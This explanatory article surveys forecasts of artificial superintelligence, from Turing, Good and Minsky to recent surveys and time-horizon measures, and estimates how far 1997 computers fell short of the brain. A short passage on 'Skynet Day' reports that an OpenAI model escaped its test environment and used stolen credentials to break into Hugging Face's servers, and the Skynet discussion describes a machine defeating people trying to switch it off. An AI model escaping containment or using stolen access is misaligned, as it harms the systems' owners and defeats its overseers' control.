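# When experts expect artificial superintelligence, and why 1997 would have been far too early

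## What is being forecast, and why does the year 1997 come up?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly everything. Since the 1950s, people have used essays, surveys, mathematical models and bets to guess when it might arrive. At the end of 2026, their answers range from within a year to many decades away. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because people are forecasting different things under similar names.

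Bostrom, a philosopher, defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and this definition is still used. The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a chess program that no human can beat does not qualify. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields, such as holding a conversation, they do much worse than one person. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious.

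### Lower bars than superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". A group led by Dan Hendrycks instead scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. Other definitions are based on effects, such as "transformative AI", which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

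The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more exactly, as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The paper reports on a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments).

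The largest surveys of AI researchers use two other terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. An earlier survey, from 2012/13, used a weaker definition of HLMI, a machine that can at least match an ordinary person in most professions. Comparing dates across these surveys without checking the wording can therefore mislead.

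Suppose a company sells an AI with no body that does all desk work, including law, accounting and programming, better than nine in ten professionals, but at three times their cost. It would count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition. It would not be HLMI, because it cannot wire a house and costs more than the people it replaces. It would not be FAOL either, because electricians would still have jobs that no machine can do. It would also fall well short of superintelligence, which would have to be much smarter than the best professionals.

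The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold, uses milestones based on AI's role within an AI company. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when a company would prefer its automated researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is the closest of the three to superintelligence, though an AI could reach it without being much smarter than the experts.

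| Milestone | Whom the machine has to beat | Does physical work count? | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as the forecasting panel defines it | a 90th-percentile professional | no | five times human labour |
| HLMI, since 2016 | human workers, at every task | yes | cheaper than human labour |
| FAOL | human workers, in every occupation | yes | cheaper than human labour |
| TED-AI | top human experts | no | none |
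| Superintelligence | the best human brains, by a wide margin | not specified | none |

A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without qualifying as HLMI. One that outthought every scientist alive but cost a billion dollars a day would be too expensive to count as HLMI.

Milestones about AI research get so much attention because of a possible feedback loop called the intelligence explosion. The argument, roughly as Grace and colleagues put it to their respondents, is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. People who accept this argument will expect superintelligence soon after AI can automate research, but others may agree with them on the date of AGI and expect superintelligence decades later.

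Forecasts can also refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate the first appearance of a capability, its deployment in products, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The surveys ask about the earliest stage, with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The RAND review, which language models drafted under the researchers' direction, wrongly describes FAOL in its summary as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which the survey's wording rules out.

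### Reading a forecast

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years, and a single date leaves out most of that information. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Her median year is 2045, meaning that she thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by then as later. Her ten-per-cent year is 2030. If HLMI arrived in 2031, fourteen years before her median, that would be only weak evidence against her forecast, because she had given it a better than one-in-ten chance of arriving by then. Arrival in 2027 would be stronger evidence against it. The ten-per-cent year is therefore more useful than the median for judging whether a date was too early to be plausible.

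Forecasts also come with conditions, which can shift the median by more than a decade and leave the early end of the forecast almost unchanged. Suppose the same forecaster gave her figures on the assumption that no war, ban or economic collapse interrupts research. Suppose she also thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an interruption bad enough to keep HLMI away for the whole century. Then all her probabilities shrink by a fifth, and her overall chance of HLMI by 2045 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Her overall median is the year in which her conditional figure reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Drawing straight lines between her three points puts that year at about 2059. Her ten-per-cent year moves only from 2030 to about 2031.

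Real forecasts have conditions like hers. Grace and colleagues told people answering the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They gave no such instruction before the FAOL question, which may be one reason, though they are not sure, why respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year if this happens. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Treating 2050 as the year with even odds gives roughly a 40% chance by then, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is too strong a summary. The 40% is only rough because the two medians may come from different people.

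### Measuring computers and tasks

Whether superintelligence was possible in a given year depends partly on how much computing power was available. A computer's speed is measured in operations per second. Older writers often use MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and newer ones use FLOP/s, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Bostrom writes "ops" for operations per second, and puts the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. These units are not strictly interchangeable, but Bostrom's low and high estimates for the human brain differ by three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand), so small mismatches between units matter little.

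Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while speed is the number of operations a computer performs per second. A computer that performs 10¹² operations per second for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10¹⁸ operations in total. People often confuse the two, and a footnote in the RAND review defines training compute as operations per second. The distinction matters because a computer might be fast enough to run a trained AI but far too slow to train it. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computing, can make up some of a shortfall in either speed or training compute.

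Many recent forecasts of what AI can do use a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success changes with the time the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

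METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works alone. The AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. Most jobs are messier than the test tasks and depend on knowing the workplace, so even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job.

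*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of a time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten.

METR has since had to lengthen the test. The title of the 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore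 weak evidence about work that needs judgment, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires ability at both kinds of work.

Forecasters also give ranges for time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. The median was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and the same chance of more than 40.

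### The date in the film

The year 1997 comes from a film. In James Cameron's *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a robot from the future, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, explains how the world ends. The United States hands its strategic defence to a computer network called Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and learns at what the robot calls "a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, which would be a very quick intelligence explosion. Skynet then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

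Nobody offered 1997 as a forecast. The Associated Press reporters Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, doubt that Cameron meant to give a warning, and they repeat the legend that the first *Terminator* film grew out of a fever dream. Even in the story, the engineers of the 1990s need technology from the future to build Skynet. Their company works from the damaged chip of an earlier robot, sent back from 2029.

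Kellman and Bahr report that "Skynet Day" has become shorthand for 22 July 2026, the day news spread that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Self-awareness is also different from superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition, a machine could be superintelligent without feeling anything, and being conscious wouldn't necessarily make it very intelligent. August 1997 is worth testing as a date for superintelligence because of the rest of the scene, in which a machine improves quickly and defeats the people who try to switch it off.

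### Two ways of being too early

A superintelligence in 1997 might have been "ahead of schedule" in two senses. The first is that it would have come earlier than forecasts allowed. For modern forecasts, a reasonable cut-off is the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance of superintelligence, since the forecaster considers a date well before that improbable. Older writers seldom gave probabilities, so a single date in a 1960s essay is probably best read as roughly a median, with unknown uncertainty on either side.

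The other sense is that the hardware, methods and data of 1997 could not have supported superintelligence. This does not depend on what anyone believed, since forecasters can be too optimistic or too cautious about what current technology allows. It is also harder to judge, because nobody knows the minimum amount of computing a superintelligence would need. The human brain and the AI systems built since then are useful comparisons, but neither rules out a better design that would have needed less.

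## Did anyone writing before 1997 expect it by then?

Yes, but only a handful did. The clearest case is I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist who in 1970 expected a machine far cleverer than any human by 1994, give or take ten years. Most of the other famous early forecasts were for machines at about human level or below, and a 1972 poll suggests that most computer scientists in the field expected even those to take longer.

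### From Turing to Minsky

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made a much-quoted early forecast about a game he proposed, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which (Turing, 1950). He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A machine that played the game that well could still be far short of superintelligence. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date for that.

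Turing based his prediction more on programming than on hardware. He put the storage capacity of the brain at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, leaned towards the lower figure, and thought 10⁹ would be enough for the imitation game. Computers were already fast enough, since the parts of a 1950 machine worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, if they never threw anything away. He suggested it would be quicker to write a program resembling a child's mind and then teach it. His calculation shows that fifty years might be enough if people knew what to write, but not that they would know, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

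Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, was bolder. In a 1957 talk he pointed to programs that, in his view, already thought, learned and created. He expected them to improve quickly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

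Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work that a man can do". The web page *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the usual date, 1965, which would make the forecast due by 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, dates it to 1960, which would make it due by 1980.

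Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant full human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. That isn't a strong reason, because workers have a comparative advantage wherever they are least far behind, so people could have one even if machines were better at everything. Simon probably meant that machines would be technically able to do every job, but that in some jobs it would still pay to employ a person. On that reading, he was forecasting human-level machines without the low cost that HLMI requires, and he wasn't forecasting anything beyond human level.

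Good was the one who forecast superintelligence itself, and he did so repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain", if it came within a century at all, would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

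In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. He argued that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution needed billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he thought the later steps, from lizard to baby and from baby to the infant Newton, would be comparatively easy. He estimated the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion. Even if his argument is right, it only explains why superintelligence might soon follow a machine with a lizard's intelligence, not why anyone should have expected such a machine by the 1970s.

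Good's 1965 article defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is at least as demanding as Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in practically every field rather than all of them. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. August 1997 falls within that range, about three years after its midpoint.

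Marvin Minsky, also an AI pioneer, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 and died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite, predicting that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. His evidence was that machines could already play games, learn to play them better, and handle some abstract mathematics and ordinary language.

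People often attribute a more extreme forecast to Minsky. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would reach genius level a few months later, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". That implied superintelligence before 1980. Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and later said Darrach had made it up.

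Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled that his real view had been closer to a remark by John McCarthy, a fellow pioneer, that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years". But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this remark is from 1981, so Minsky may not have held that view in 1970.

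### What their colleagues thought

Simon, Good and Minsky were unusual. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and some eminent people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky suggested that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, responded to another of Minsky's hopes for the 704 by asking how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

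The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that a study group for the US Air Force expected machines alone to do little thinking "of military significance" before 1980. He proposed that people and computers work closely together until then. He estimated that this cooperation would take five years to develop, which would leave fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

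The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published it in 1973 with almost no description of the method. It isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the results: 0% said five years, 1% said ten, 17% said twenty, 19% said fifty and 25% said more than fifty.

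Probably a little over a quarter of those polled expected human-level machines by about 1992. These figures give 18%, but they add up to 62, not 100, so they are probably head counts with percentage signs added by mistake. In that case the share was 18 people out of 62, or 29%. Firschein and Coles published a table of what appears to be the same poll in 1973, and it gives a similar 27% for twenty years or less, with 32% for twenty to fifty years and 42% for more than fifty.

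That figure is a share of people, not a probability, because nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Someone who answered "fifty years" might still have given 1997 a one-in-ten chance. The poll also doesn't cover superintelligence. It did ask about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, which about half of those who answered called negligible and most of the rest called substantial.

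Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, uses the poll to argue that early AI researchers don't quite deserve their reputation for overoptimism. She counts 63 respondents, far more than the eleven other people known to have made predictions before 1980. The respondents' median answer was fifty years, or 2022, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys up to 2015. The optimists of the 1960s chose to speak in public, and people with exciting views are more likely to do that. Researchers may also have been more hopeful in 1960 and changed their minds by 1972, but nobody polled them earlier, so we can't tell.

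### Why the optimism faded

The main reason was that the early programs did not scale up. They worked on small, tidy problems, and researchers had hoped the same principles would work on larger ones. Many had also believed that playing great chess required the core of human intellect, and that a program that mastered it would therefore be most of the way to general intelligence.

One obstacle was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities to search multiplies with every step. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. When Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, it was growing very fast. He recalled that by the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be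 just that".

Governments also became less willing to fund the field. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there was no working machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the American military research agency, reduced its AI funding at about the same time.

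It is less clear how much the cuts mattered. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", when the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up. But researchers shifted their goal from general problem-solvers to "expert systems", programs that captured how specialists make decisions in one narrow field. One of these, R1, prepared computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

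So the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful products rather than when machines would match people. Senior researchers were also wary of repeating the overoptimism of the 1960s. In 1977 McCarthy said progress would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and take five to 500 years. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which AI researchers warned against inflated expectations.

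Muehlhauser thinks a careful reader could have seen the problem sooner, though he allows that it is easier to see in hindsight. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND, but the AI community hardly responded. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but he found the criticisms largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

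### Vinge rules out 1997

Predicted dates for human-level AI became rare after 1970. One collection of forecasts contains only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their forecasts by extrapolating trends in computer power.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied on the hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been saying much the same for the previous thirty years, so he gave explicit dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction was a little broader than artificial superintelligence, because the greater intelligence could also come from computer networks that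 "wake up", people closely linked to computers, or biological improvements to the brain.

Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines disagreed about how close computers were to the human brain in computing power. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand. Most agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

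Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He gave no probabilities, but if "surprised" meant he saw less than a 10% chance of arrival before 2005, then 1997 was at least eight years too early for him.

| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | When | Superintelligence by 1997? |
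|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | a machine that fools three interrogators in ten | about 2000 | no |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | machines able to do any human job | 1980 or 1985 | no, human level only |
| Minsky, 1961 | machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | "within our lifetime" | possibly |
| Good, 1962 | an intelligence explosion | 1978 | yes |
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | by 2000, more likely than not | probably |
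| Minsky, 1967 | machines capable in most fields of intellect | roughly 1992–1997 | no, about human level |
| Good, 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | yes, near the middle of the range |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | no |

### Ninety-five predictions

Some forecasts may be famous because they were wrong, so a wider collection is a useful check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had put together for the Singularity Institute, an AI research group. They had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level machines.

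Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence or only a partial form of AI, they used that date unchanged, so the collection mixes milestones. They classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. The non-expert group includes Armstrong himself, who predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by that date.

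Forecasters most often chose a date about twenty years away. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit. They had expected this, because people become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback. They also argued that it is much easier to predict how long steady work will take than when someone will have a new idea, and pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

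They also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

The collection's weaknesses make "always twenty years away" too simple a summary. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, notes that many early sceptics declared AI impossible, so they gave no date and are missing from the chart. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later clean-up, removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, added a few new ones and ended with 65. In that version, the median forecast was thirty years away, and the six earliest forecasts were all shorter than that. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been about 1.6%, or one half to the sixth power. The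 founders of AI therefore seem to have expected a shorter wait than later forecasters did.

Muehlhauser adds that 46 of the 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social networks might have found quite different dates.

The published totals also give a rough range for how many people named a year up to 1997. The maximum is 15, because any such prediction had failed by 2012 and Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failures among their 95. The seven AI researchers in the AI Impacts version who made predictions before 2000 had a median date of 1988, so about four of them expected human-level AI by then, which gives a rough minimum. The eight futurists who made predictions before 2000 had a median of 2031.

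## How far did the computers of 1997 fall short?

By the two best-known estimates of the human brain's computing power, the fastest computer of 1997 was between 67 and 67,000 times too slow to match it. The personal computers that many AI researchers used were at least a million times too slow. The gap in training compute was wider. The fastest machine of 1997 would have needed about 440,000 years to train GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that was not superintelligent.

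Writers on the subject use the human brain as a stand-in because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need.

### Bostrom's count of signals

Neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, connect to each other at junctions called synapses. Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting the signals that cross those junctions. He took 10¹¹ neurons with about 5 × 10³ synapses each. Signals cross each synapse about 10² times a second on average, and he guessed that each signal carries 5 bits of information. Multiplying the four numbers gives

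10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The product is really a number of bits per second. Bostrom counted each bit as one operation, which is convenient, but he gave no argument for it.

Bostrom regarded the result as close to an upper limit. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the background noise, so much of the activity may be repetition that a well-written program could leave out. However, whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Counting 100 signals a second divides time into ten-millisecond steps, and a simulation with one-millisecond steps would need ten times as many operations. He made no allowance for this because he thought his other numbers were too high. Allowing for it would have delayed his forecast by only three to five years, since he expected computers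 to get ten times faster in about that time.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, whose work engineers could already imitate. The retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection in a similar video image, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

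Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, compared with 2.5 million in Bostrom's calculation. Moravec agreed that 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does, without simulating each neuron individually.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the scaling from the retina to the whole brain. He scaled by size, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion versus 100 million). Scaling by neuron count would put the brain at 10¹² instructions per second, which the fastest computer of 1997 could already reach. Size is probably the better guide, because neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to have many more connections than those in the retina. Still, a fairly reasonable change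 of measure changes the answer by a factor of 100, so 10¹⁴ is only a rough estimate.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, used 256 special chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would have given the two players about equal computing power for the game, as their close match suggested.

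This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If he had guessed one three-thousandth, he would have estimated from the same match that the brain runs at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Deep Blue's speed was also of little use outside chess, and Moravec rated its general-purpose power at only a thousand MIPS.

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his own lower estimate. He saw no reason to think the retina is less efficient than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to be more efficient, since evolution has probably done more to streamline a basic job like finding edges. But he noted that programmers can replace a thousand neurons with a short program only if they know what those neurons do, and they may not find out until they have built a whole working brain without such shortcuts. In that case, the first artificial brain would need something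 closer to 10¹⁷, and the lower estimate would apply to the second.

### Later estimates

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for the Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, a range that includes both older figures. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

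Carlsmith gave more weight to methods like Bostrom's, which model the brain's mechanisms, than to methods like Moravec's. It is unclear how much computing a program would need to do everything the retina does, and some newer models of retinal neurons suggest higher estimates. The rest of the brain may also work differently from the retina.

His own range is rough too, and he warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. Neuroscientists know little about how nervous systems process information. They have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

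Estimates for copying a brain in detail are much higher. In 2005 a Swiss project called Blue Brain set out to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons, with their branching shapes and electrical channels, on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Scaling the simulation up to his own count of 10¹¹ neurons gives ten times as much, so he may have counted only part of the brain. Grace (2015) cites a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom with figures of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the cells' electrical and chemical activity the copy has to include.

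An artificial mind probably doesn't need that detail. Carlsmith points out that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that a mind needs that much, and none of the methods he reviewed directly gives the minimum.

### The machines of 1997

From June 1997, the fastest computer was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. It had 104 cabinets and covered about 230 square metres, according to *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* by TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year. Bostrom's figure of 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second is close to the theoretical peak that TOP500 gives for June, 1.45 × 10¹². By November the machine had more processors, and TOP500's *ASCI Red* lists a peak of 1.83 × 10¹² for that month, with 1.34 × 10¹² achieved on Linpack, a standard test in which computers solve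 large systems of equations.

The shortfall is each brain estimate divided by 1.5 × 10¹². A personal computer in 1997 ran at about 100 MIPS, or 10⁸ instructions per second.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | ASCI Red too slow by a factor of | 100-MIPS computer too slow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 67 | 1 million |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 670 | 10 million |
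| Bostrom, from signals | 10¹⁷ | 67,000 | 1 billion |
| Bostrom, at Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 13 million | 200 billion |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 670 million | 10 trillion |

Slow hardware wouldn't by itself rule out intelligence, because a program that needs 67 times the available speed can still run at one sixty-seventh of the pace. In the 25 days that Skynet takes to become self-aware, a mind that needed 10¹⁴ operations per second would have done about nine hours of human thinking on ASCI Red, and one that needed 10¹⁷ would have done 32 seconds. Both would have been too slow to outmanoeuvre the people trying to switch them off.

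The computer would also need enough memory to hold such a mind. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 10¹⁴ bytes. ASCI Red initially had 1.2 × 10¹² bytes of memory, about one-eightieth of that total, and its disks held only about ten times as much as its memory.

More money could have made up the shortfall only at the low end of the range. Bostrom mentions a computer with twice ASCI Red's speed that the US government had ordered for $94 million. At that price, 10¹⁴ operations per second would have cost about $3.1 billion and 10¹⁷ about $3.1 trillion. A rich government could have afforded the first, assuming that engineers could make 33 such machines work as one. Moravec doubted that anyone would want to, because he saw little point in using a scarce twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real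 people were available.

Personal computers were another possible source of computing power. A million of them at 100 MIPS each would have matched Moravec's estimate. Bostrom describes a project that hoped to get 10¹³ operations per second from a hundred thousand volunteers' computers while their screen savers were running. This approach suits tasks that split into independent pieces, such as trying every possible key to a code. The parts of a brain simulation would have to exchange signals constantly, which Bostrom thought might become practical with better connections. He left this approach out of his comparison for 1997.

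AI researchers had access to far less than any of this. Moravec calculated that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers worked on cheaper and cheaper machines. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec says the field had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. In the 1990s many researchers used personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. After 1990 the power of their machines began to grow, doubling about every year.

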